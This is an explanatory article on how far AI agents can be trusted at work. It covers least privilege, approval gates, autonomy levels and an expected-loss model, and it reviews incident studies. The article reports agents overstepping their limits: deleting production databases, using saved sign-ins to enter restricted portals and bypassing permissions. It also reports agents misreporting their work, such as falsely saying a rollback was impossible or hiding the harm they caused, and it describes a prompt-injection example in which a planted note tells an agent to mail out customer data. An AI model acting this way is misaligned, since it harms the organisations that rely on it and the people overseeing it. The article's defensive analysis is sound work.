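# Which AI agent deployments are reasonable now: bounded internal tasks, read-only tools and approval before action

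## What the advice says, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to answer support requests, change code and investigate faults, and each must decide what its agents may do on their own. The common advice in 2026 is to start with bounded, internal tasks whose errors people can undo, give the agent read access before write access, and have a person approve consequential actions before the agent takes them.

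### One agent and one failed job

Suppose a retailer runs a nightly job that copies the day's sales from its shops into a reporting database. At ten past two the job stops with an error, and an agent starts looking for the cause. It opens the job's log and finds that a column the job needs no longer exists. It reads the job's code, then the list of recent changes to the shop database, and finds that someone renamed the column the previous afternoon. By the time an engineer arrives in the morning, the agent has written a short report that gives the cause and suggests a one-line fix.

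Each of those steps is a tool call, a request by the agent for a tool to do something such as read a file, run a command or send a message. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into requests, carries them out and returns the results, which the model uses to choose the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term "agent" for systems in which the model controls this sequence of steps. A simple chatbot or a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative is therefore not an agent, even though it uses a model.

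To open the log, the agent needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the log server checks before it responds. The credential's rights limit what the agent can do there, regardless of its instructions. A read-only tool returns information and cannot change the system it reads. A write action changes a system's state or has an effect outside it, which includes sending, paying and deleting as well as editing. The agent above only read until it had its answer. Applying the fix or restarting the job would be a write action, and posting the report in the team's chat is a minor one. If the engineers want the agent to test its fix first, they can give it a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where commands run but cannot reach the live database. The sandbox would contain a copy of the job and some invented sales figures.

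Least privilege is the security principle of granting only the access that a task needs. Here that means read access to one log, one code repository and one list of changes, for as long as the investigation lasts. The principle matters partly because models make mistakes and are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in a document, page or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a customer might type a sentence into the delivery-notes field telling any AI system that reads it to mail the customer table to an outside address, and the failing job might copy that field into its log. The agent has to read the log, but the engineers can make sure it has no credential for the customer table and no tool that sends mail. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a similar case, in which an injected prompt tricks a data-lookup agent into sending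 raw customer records instead of a summary. Even without an attacker, a model may pass on more data than the user intended.

### Three separate decisions

Whoever deploys this agent decides which task to give it, which permissions to grant and what oversight to impose. Each decision can change without the other two, so they are better treated separately than as one question about how far to trust the agent.

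An agent's permissions affect how much harm a mistake can do, even when the task and oversight stay the same. For example, an agent might investigate the cause of a failure overnight and leave a report for an engineer to read in the morning. If it has narrow, read-only credentials, a mistake will probably result in a wrong report and a wasted hour. If someone gives it the database administrator's password because that was quicker to set up, a mistaken command could delete a table before the engineer reads the report.

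Oversight can also vary while the agent's access stays the same. If the agent has permission to restart the job, the retailer can put an approval gate in front of the restart, a point where software holds the action until a person accepts or rejects it. Or the retailer can let the agent restart the job and tell the engineer afterwards.

The task can also change while the agent's access stays the same. For example, someone could leave the read-only credentials and the morning report as they are, but ask the agent which staff members caused the most failures this year, for use in their performance reviews. The agent still changes no system, but somebody could now miss a promotion because of an error. Least privilege gives no protection here, because the agent already has only the access the task needs.

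### The guidance of May 2026

The fullest official statement of the advice is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The centre wrote it with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two United States agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It came out on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) announced it.

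Its strictest recommendation, in the introduction, is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies add that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

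The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then apply safeguards to match. They set no threshold for "low-risk", so two careful organisations could follow this advice and disagree about what qualifies.

The document restricts agents to low-risk tasks but also spends pages on controls for high-impact actions. The most likely reason is that a harmless task can lead to a harmful action through a series of tool calls. The overnight agent, for example, starts with a log file, and a few reasonable steps later the obvious repair is to rename a column in the live shop database. In their advice on design, the agencies ask for oversight mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activities by itself. On this reading, the approval gate is there to catch high-impact actions that come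 up during low-risk tasks, and it does not make high-risk tasks acceptable.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases. An agent starts with a restricted set of actions, perhaps in a sandbox, and gains access and autonomy as its operators come to understand its limits. Operators use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand the agent's access and autonomy, and failures are grounds for reducing them. The agencies don't specify how many successful runs or what error rate would justify an expansion, so deployers have to set those thresholds themselves, which is the hardest part of widening permissions.

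The advice is more specific about approval. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Any request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

One of the document's scenarios shows why the agencies want several controls at once. A company gives a software-update agent write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion, since installing patches does not require permission to erase firewall logs. Requiring approval for log deletion could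 also have prevented it, even with overly broad permissions. An appendix adds that credentials should cover only the exact resources, operations and times the job needs, and should expire when the job ends.

The agencies conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". If restarting the sales job needs approval, either somebody gets a phone call at two in the morning or the sales report is late. The agencies accept this kind of inconvenience and delay without trying to measure it. They argue from hypothetical scenarios and give no failure rates or estimates of how much harm each control prevents. Their guidance deserves weight as the considered judgement of people who defend networks, but evidence about how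 often and how badly agents fail has to come from experiments and public incidents.

### Where the advice comes from

Much of this advice predates AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder surveyed ways to protect data on shared computers. Their principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A footnote traces the passage to a 1974 article. Levchenko (2017) still taught the principle from the original page in *Principles*, a lecture for a university course on computer security. The first reason Saltzer and Schroeder give for the principle is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason does not depend on attackers, so it also applies to an internal agent that nobody hostile can reach.

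The same paper contains other parts of today's advice. Its glossary distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. It also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. This is close to an approval gate. Under the heading "separation of privilege", Saltzer and Schroeder recommend locks that need two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. They were also suspicious of systems that check a user's authority once and remember the answer. Half a century later, the six agencies warn of the same fault in agents, where an attacker can exploit the outdated result of a permission check made at start-up.

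The minimum set of privileges is harder to work out for an agent than for the programs of 1975. An ordinary program follows steps that its programmer wrote down, so a patient administrator can work out which privileges it needs, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Nobody knew before the investigation that the explanation for the failed job was in the shop database's list of changes, and an agent without access to that list would have got stuck. This uncertainty makes it more tempting to grant extra privileges.

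The idea of grading how much a machine does by itself comes from a different field. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. Researchers at the time used the term "supervisory control" when a machine makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. Later writers took a ten-step scale of automation from the 1978 report. At a step near the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.

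OpenAI's guide for people who build agents combines several of these ideas. The guide is undated, but Werner (2025), in *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, reported its publication on 22 April 2025. OpenAI separates data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which change records or send messages. It recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can write or only read, whether people can reverse its effects, which account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. Software can use the rating to pause a high-risk call for a further check or to pass it to a person. OpenAI says people should oversee order cancellations, large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

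OpenAI and the six agencies agree on controls but differ on where to begin. The agencies see the opportunity in repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work. OpenAI tells developers to look first at workflows that have resisted automation because they need judgement, such as refund approvals, insurance claims and vendor security reviews. Ordinary software often handles well-defined work more cheaply than an agent does, so agents offer the greatest advantage in messier cases, but their mistakes are also harder to notice there. Neither preference is surprising, since OpenAI sells the models that such agents run on, and the agencies, whose job is to defend networks, have little to gain from a bold deployment.

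### Autonomy and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, though discussions of agents often treat it as something that arrives when models get good enough. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Capability is how well the agent performs, for instance on benchmark tests. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy however capable it is, while a mediocre agent can run unattended on a simple task with a narrow scope.

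The paper describes one imaginary agent at five levels, each defined by the user's role. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools and is asked for the same report, on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column applies the same roles to the overnight job.

| Level and user's role | The research report, after Feng and colleagues | The failed overnight job |
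|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The engineer investigates; the agent explains a line of the log when asked |
| 2. Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent reads the log while the engineer reads the code |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for direction; the user comments but cannot take over | The agent investigates and asks which of two suspect changes looks more likely |
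| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent investigates and waits for a yes before it restarts the job |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the activity log or switch it off | The agent investigates, repairs and restarts; the engineer can watch or shut it down |

Approval before action puts the user at level four of five on this scale, which leaves the agent more autonomy than the term suggests. In the research example, the agent at that level displays its plan without asking for comments and decides by itself which datasets to analyse. The user supplies passwords on request and approves or rejects the agent's chosen report format. Feng and colleagues consider level four ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and they recommend level one for high-stakes work that takes expertise. This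 fits the six agencies' position that approval gates go together with low-risk tasks, so an organisation that relies on a gate to make a dangerous task safe is following only part of the advice.

Feng and colleagues have two worries about level four. The first is that a user who has lost interest may approve whatever appears on the screen, which would make level four only slightly safer than level five. For example, they judge that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after one simple approval pose similar risks. They also doubt that an agent can reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. The agencies' rule that designers or operators decide what needs approval addresses this second worry, at least for actions that somebody thought of in advance, but it doesn't address the first.

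Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the tools available to it. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through thousands of sums in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. For a deployer, agency depends largely on what the agent is permitted to do, and autonomy on how closely people oversee it.

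A stronger model therefore addresses only part of the risk. If the retailer replaces the model behind its overnight agent with a better one, the diagnoses will probably improve, which is a fair reason to reconsider the approval gate. But the agent's credentials would still give it the same access, and a table deleted by mistake would still be lost. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may run. Under their scheme, a change of model or a new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to submit the agent for evaluation again.

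## The argument for choosing tasks by what an error would cost

An organisation that is picking a first job for an agent will naturally ask how often the agent gets that job right. The advice to start with low-risk tasks adds another consideration, which is how much it costs when the agent gets the job wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

- Agents still make harmful errors in ordinary work, including work that no attacker interferes with.
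- It is hard to predict which errors they will make.
- The deployer controls what an error can reach, because the deployer chooses the task, the credentials and the tools.

If all of this is true, organisations should choose tasks by how much harm an error would do as well as by the agent's success rate. The argument also relies on the rarely stated assumption that the harm from an error varies more between tasks than the error rate does. If every error did about the same harm, organisations could choose by success rate alone.

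### Expected loss

A short formula shows how these quantities combine. If an agent takes *n* actions, the expected loss is

*L* = *n* · *p* · [*q* · *F* + (1 − *q*) · *H*]

*p* is the chance that an action is a harmful error, and *q* is the chance that somebody catches the error and undoes it. *F* is the cost of undoing it, and *H* is the full harm if nobody does. The product *n* · *p* is the expected number of errors, and the expression in brackets is the average cost of one error.

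In a hypothetical example, the retailer's overnight agent has two jobs. In log triage, it sorts a thousand error messages by urgency. In production changes, it alters the live shop database ten times.

| | Log triage | Production changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (*n*) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Error rate (*p*) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catching and undoing an error (*q*) | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Repair cost (*F*) | $5 | $5,000 |
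| Full harm (*H*) | $200 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected number of errors | 50 | 0.05 |
| Average cost of one error | $8.90 | $502,500 |
| Expected loss (*L*) | $445 | $25,125 |

The agent is ten times more accurate at production changes, yet the retailer should expect to lose 56 times as much money on them. The agent would have to make one error in about 11,300 changes, instead of one in 200, to bring that loss down to $445 through accuracy alone. The retailer has easier options. Better backups that raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.98 would cut the expected loss to $1,245. Narrower credentials that kept the cost of any single error below $20,000 would cut it to $625 with the old backups.

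The losses are also rare and large, which the average doesn't show. All ten production changes go through without an error about 95% of the time, but about one time in forty the retailer loses a million dollars. A month without errors is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, and a small firm might sensibly refuse the risk even if the average loss looked affordable.

The formula leaves out what the work is worth. Log triage pays for itself if sorting a message is worth more than 45 cents. A production change has to be worth more than $2,512, and some are. The formula also leaves out the risk of having someone else do the job. An engineer who makes the same changes with the same error rate exposes the retailer to the same loss, so the fair comparison is between the agent and whoever would otherwise do the job.

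The formula also assumes that every error has the same chance and the same cost, but an agent that misreads a naming convention may repeat the mistake a thousand times within hours. These limitations make the formula better for ranking tasks than for setting a budget. Deployers are least likely to know the value of *p*, and much of the recent research on agent failures is relevant to estimating it.

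### Replaying reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most careful test so far. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds publicly reported incidents offline and puts other models in the position of the agent that failed. AI agents do most of the searching and building, and models from other vendors review their work.

The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and verified 244 of them against the most detailed source available. In 199 of these, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and the team could reproduce the incident without training a model. From this catalogue they built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

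Each replication contains a task, a simulated workplace with invented data, and a hazard, which is the part of the environment that the original report identified as the cause of the harm. A matched control removes only the hazard. For example, one replication recreates an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database. The agent has to fix a bug, and the hazard is a test suite that uses the live database, so running the tests erases its records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

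After each session, ordinary code checks the files, database rows, payments and sent mail for harm. It doesn't use the agent's own account. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, so a deployer who relies on the agent's summary to notice mistakes should assume a low value of *q*.

Five models ran three times in each condition. The table gives the share of incident sessions (those with the hazard present) in which each model caused harm.

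| Model | All replications | No attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | Unchecked authority | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 32% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 43% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 29% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 44% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 43% | 21% |

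In the matched controls, the overall harm rate was at most 1% for every model. The difference between incident and control sessions was largest in some individual cases. In one replication, based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals, the five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

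The 18% to 33% range does not measure *p* for everyday work, because Wang and colleagues deliberately put a hazard in the agent's path and chose situations in which some agent had already failed. In a real deployment, *p* also depends on how often such hazards occur. If one job in a hundred contained a hazard and the agent failed on a quarter of those jobs, *p* would be 0.25%.

The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, needs similar care because a replication counts if any model caused harm even once. The five main models caused no harm in 51 replications. The team then tried older and weaker models, or restored missing details to the replication, such as how a product displays images, and reproduced the harm in 39 of the 51.

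The team designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could not cause the reported harm, and checked this with scripted runs. The low harm rate in the controls is therefore little evidence of how careful the models were. But it does show that arranging the environment differently can make the same task, done by the same model, nearly harmless. This directly supports the premise that the deployer controls what an error can reach.

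The study's main weakness is its simulation. All five models ran in one simple agent program, whereas commercial products add their own instructions and safeguards. As a check, the team ran two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, unattended on ten replications of destructive actions. Both caused harm in every run of one replication and in no run of the other nine. The same models did almost exactly as badly in the team's own program. This is reassuring about the simulation, but ten replications is a small sample.

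### How predictable the errors are

Wang and colleagues also found that the particular replication accounted for 75% of the variance in harm rate, the kind of root cause for 18% and the model for 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the remaining 39.

The 2% is partly a result of the design, because the team tested five fairly recent models in a deliberately varied set of situations. The share would probably be larger with a wider range of models. But a deployer choosing between these five has much the same comparison to make. Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6-luna would roughly halve the harm rate in these situations, while removing the hazard would bring it close to zero.

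These results complicate the premise that errors are hard to predict. When the team restarted harmful sessions from the moment of the mistake and let the same model choose again, it classed only 14 of 208 as rare slips. Anyone who knew about the hazard could have predicted most of these errors quite well, but people often learn about the hazard from the incident.

They also can't count on the agent to point out the hazard. The team examined 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent never named the hazard in its own text before it acted, even in the 64 sessions where it had already read a tool output that revealed it.

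Warnings helped when they were specific. The team took the replications that each model failed most often and added a note after every tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one of its 40 sessions, and no other model caused harm in more than 62% of its sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the rates stayed between 83% and 98%. But anyone who can write such a warning already knows about the hazard, and removing the hazard is often better.

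An agent's stated confidence may not show which jobs need checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the success rate on average, separately from the ability to tell likely failures from likely successes. Better calibration did not guarantee that ability. For example, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the job that went wrong. In the same tests, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, so a few successful rehearsals don't establish what the agent will do next time.

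### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, and 72 caused real-world harm. The rest come from vendors' evaluations and threat reports. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of real-world harm. Sixty-two of those 72 cases involved no attacker.

The most common cause of real harm, in 23 of the 72 cases, was an agent acting on the wrong database, file path, recipient, account or amount. Another 21 cases came from unchecked authority, where the agent did roughly what someone asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would require someone to confirm, limit or narrow in scope. For example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. Agents that went beyond the scope of their task caused another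 10 cases, and agents that broke an explicit instruction caused 7. The most common result was lost data.

These counts come from AI models' readings of the reports, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the original labels, it agreed on the cause in 55. The labellers also used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted, so it is partly a leftover category.

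The two leading causes, wrong targets and unchecked authority, both support choosing tasks by the harm an error would do. Acting on the wrong target does almost no harm if the overnight agent has credentials only for a copy of the sales database. Unchecked authority is defined as the absence of a limit that people would expect for a human employee. Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege for both causes, with production credentials kept in an account the agent cannot use and a person approving destructive commands and payments.

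Defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, and these cases contain none. None of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 138 sessions with untrusted instructions ended in harm, but 26% of its sessions without an attacker did. An organisation that tests its agent only against hostile text could therefore get a perfect result and still miss most of the harm the agent might cause.

### Why counts of incidents are not failure rates

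*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm to a real party. The registry's creators disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

Of the 81 harmful events, 34 (42%) involved no attacker, compared with 86% in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Part of the gap arises because the teams used different criteria for what to count. Wang and colleagues, for instance, start in 2025 and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately from real-world harm. Whether most real harm involves no attacker therefore depends on the catalogue, but a large part of it involves none in both, which is enough to support choosing tasks by how much harm an error could do.

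Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry's 24% is not the chance that an agent causes harm. The percentage depends mainly on how much security researchers publish, because 242 of the 336 records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 3 of those had a victim. Leaving out the largest source, an independent research site, raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

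Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those about agents that needed approval. However, 23 of the 25 records in the approval group are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely have victims, so the comparison cannot show whether approval prevented harm.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers only coding agents. It draws on 16,586 issues that users filed in 13 GitHub repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures, all from ordinary use. The reviewers rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. The agent violated a user's constraint or instruction in 40.4% of the failures, carried out destructive operations in 24.5% and bypassed permissions in 18.3%. Some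 failures could belong to more than one category.

In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The developer could have cancelled the database on the first day, but nobody had noticed it. Agents' false reports make such delays more likely. In 15.7% of the failures, the agent claimed without support to have done or investigated something.

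Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for over 65% of the failures, and documentation for 8.4%. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that risk rises with the agent's power to change things, though they concede that their data can't be used to calculate the probability of failure for each task. Their inference is plausible, but developers may simply give agents many more bugs to fix than documents to write.

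Its comparison of severity is more useful. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and setup were high or critical, while more than half of those in documentation and optimisation fell into the three lower grades. This comparison doesn't require knowing how often people assign each kind of work, so it is better evidence about *H* than the totals are about *p*. Selective reporting still affects it, since few people file an issue about a trivial annoyance.

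A failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of actions, and no public catalogue includes the number of actions. When an agent reads a log overnight and writes a correct report, nobody publishes anything. The ROGUE-AI catalogue contains 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The increase may be because agents became more harmful, more people used them, or journalists became more likely to report incidents. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents and OpenAI's in 50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the size and openness of those companies' user bases.

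The count of errors is unreliable too, because companies can keep failures quiet and some reports are wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved (Örn, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, 2026).

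Within days, TV4 investigated and found that the cause was human error, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reported the same denial. The broadcaster conducted the investigation itself, but a named programme director vouched for the finding, and the original claim had no comparable backing. Wang and colleagues list the story as one of two that conflicted with their sources, and they corrected details in another 76 of their 253 records.

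The deletion is still a fair example of how losses arise, because it would have been just as expensive if an agent had done it. The raw footage survived, but a backup had failed, so editors had to cut the season again and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

### Whether better models will make the argument obsolete

All this evidence concerns particular models, and models keep improving. If agents soon stop making such mistakes, organisations that choose tasks by how much damage an error could do will have given up useful automation needlessly.

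ROGUE-AI gives some support to this objection. After the main runs, the team tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They excluded 45 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned an empty reply or there was a setup error. On the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It caused no harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. Some older mistakes have also disappeared. All five main models passed 23 replications that an older or weaker model failed in the same form, including one based on a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

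The improvement is smaller than it first looks. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%, which includes the 15% of the best earlier model. A 12% rate of harm is still high for situations that have already been in the news. All five main models failed in the same 18 replications, regardless of which company made them. A higher price didn't guarantee safety either. GPT-5.6-sol cost about thirty times as much to run through the replications as GPT-5.6-luna and caused harm more often.

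Progress has also been uneven across causes of failure. Current models resist most of the published prompt injection exploits that still work on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. They do much worse when nobody has limited their authority, or when a user installs a malicious tool and asks them to set it up. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly found that gains in reliability trailed gains in accuracy in the models available at the start of 2026.

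A better model lowers *p*, and it may raise *q* if it notices its own mistakes, but it doesn't change *H*, which depends on what the agent can reach. If the error rate for production changes fell tenfold, the expected loss would be about $2,500, still more than five times that of log triage with the old model. A retailer that is pleased with ten changes a month may soon allow a hundred, which would bring the expected loss back to $25,125. If it also widened the agent's credentials, the expected loss would be higher than it was with the old model.

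The objection is right that the boundary should move as *p* falls. Tasks that were too risky become worth handing over, so a permanent list of forbidden jobs would make little sense. Deployers can test for that improvement directly, because Wang and colleagues have released their replications, and running the set on one of the main models cost between $0.54 and $47. But the set covers only mistakes that somebody has already reported, so a new model that passes every replication could still mishandle something peculiar to the retailer's own database.

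## Recoverable errors

An error is recoverable if somebody notices it in time and can undo its effects at an acceptable cost. For an agent's errors, that takes four conditions:

- Somebody notices the error while there is still time to undo it.
- Some operation restores an acceptable state, and the people responsible know about it and can run it.
- The agent cannot destroy what that operation needs, such as the backup.
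- Nobody outside the organisation has already relied on the result.

In the expected-loss formula, these conditions determine *q*, the chance that somebody catches an error and undoes it.

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets a similar test for whether a system can be restored exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper classifies what a tool call does when it succeeds as requested, so the test doesn't cover whether anyone would notice that the request was a mistake.

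An action is reversible if someone can undo it, but whether an error is recoverable also depends on what the action has already affected. A renamed database column can be renamed back, but if the new name broke a sales report and a manager has already sent the wrong totals to a supplier, the error is no longer fully recoverable. A harm is compensable if someone can make up for it without restoring what was there before, as when a refund returns a customer's money but not the week they spent without it. A harm is contained if nobody can undo it but some limit kept it small, such as a $50 cap on a payment card.

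*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns similar distinctions into a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*, a human expert's confidence in that inverse. An action that someone can only compensate for scores *w* · (1 − loss), where the loss represents what the compensation doesn't recover, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up or have an effect outside the system score 0. With full confidence and a loss of 0.3, an action scores 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so POLAR blocks it.

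Blocking every such action can make an agent worse at its tasks. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and one model's score on the shop's tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A likely reason is that customers often ask for changes that nobody can fully undo. The scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. The difficulty of undoing an action is therefore a better reason to check it than to forbid it.

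### Six hard cases

| Error | Can anyone undo it? | Who may have relied on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong person | No | The recipient | Not recoverable |
| Deleted row with a backup | Yes, if the agent can't delete the backup | Usually nobody outside | Recoverable |
| Published password | No | Anyone who copied it | Contained by changing the password |
| Bank transfer to the wrong account | Only with help from the bank or recipient | The recipient | Compensable at best |
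| Merged code that has served customers | The code, yes | Every customer it served | Code recoverable, effects compensable |
| Small wrong edits that pile up | Each one, for a while | Colleagues and customers | Recoverable only if someone notices early |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) likewise treats sending an email and posting to a public channel as irreversible. It adds another example, deleting a file from a remote store that the agent's own software doesn't control.

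Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would recover the deleted row but also erase everything that people entered today. An engineer can instead restore the backup to a separate database and copy back only the missing row. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the same problem with text files. When somebody else edited a file after the agent did, restoring the old copy erased that person's work. They had better results with a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and did not merge the edits when they overlapped.

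An organisation cannot make a leaked password secret again, but it can change the password so that the leaked one no longer works. It still has to check whether anyone used the leaked password before the change.

Reverting merged code also leaves some of its effects in place. Suppose the retailer's agent merges a change that rounds discounts the wrong way, and 3,000 customers each pay 20 cents too much before an engineer reverts it. The revert restores the code exactly, but the retailer still owes 3,000 refunds totaling $600.

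Accumulated edits are the hardest case because each edit looks safe on its own. Suppose a retailer's agent tidies customer records and, twice a day, wrongly merges the records of two people. Anyone who noticed a wrong merge could undo it the same afternoon. After 90 days, there are 180 wrong merges among thousands of correct ones. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days, even the oldest backup contains about 120 of the wrong merges, and restoring it would erase a month of orders.

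Much larger errors can also go unnoticed for months. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that one of these incidents remained undetected for that long.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, so nothing separated the agent's experiments from the real data.

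The agent then falsely stated that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported, but he nearly didn't use it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as reverting database changes. Neon, which supplied the databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so someone who believed the agent for longer than that might have lost the data.

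Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025). According to Replit's documentation, a rollback now leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. An engineer who relied on the rollback that worked for Lemkin would now recover the old code but not the missing data.

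The second deletion happened on 26 February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began building duplicates.

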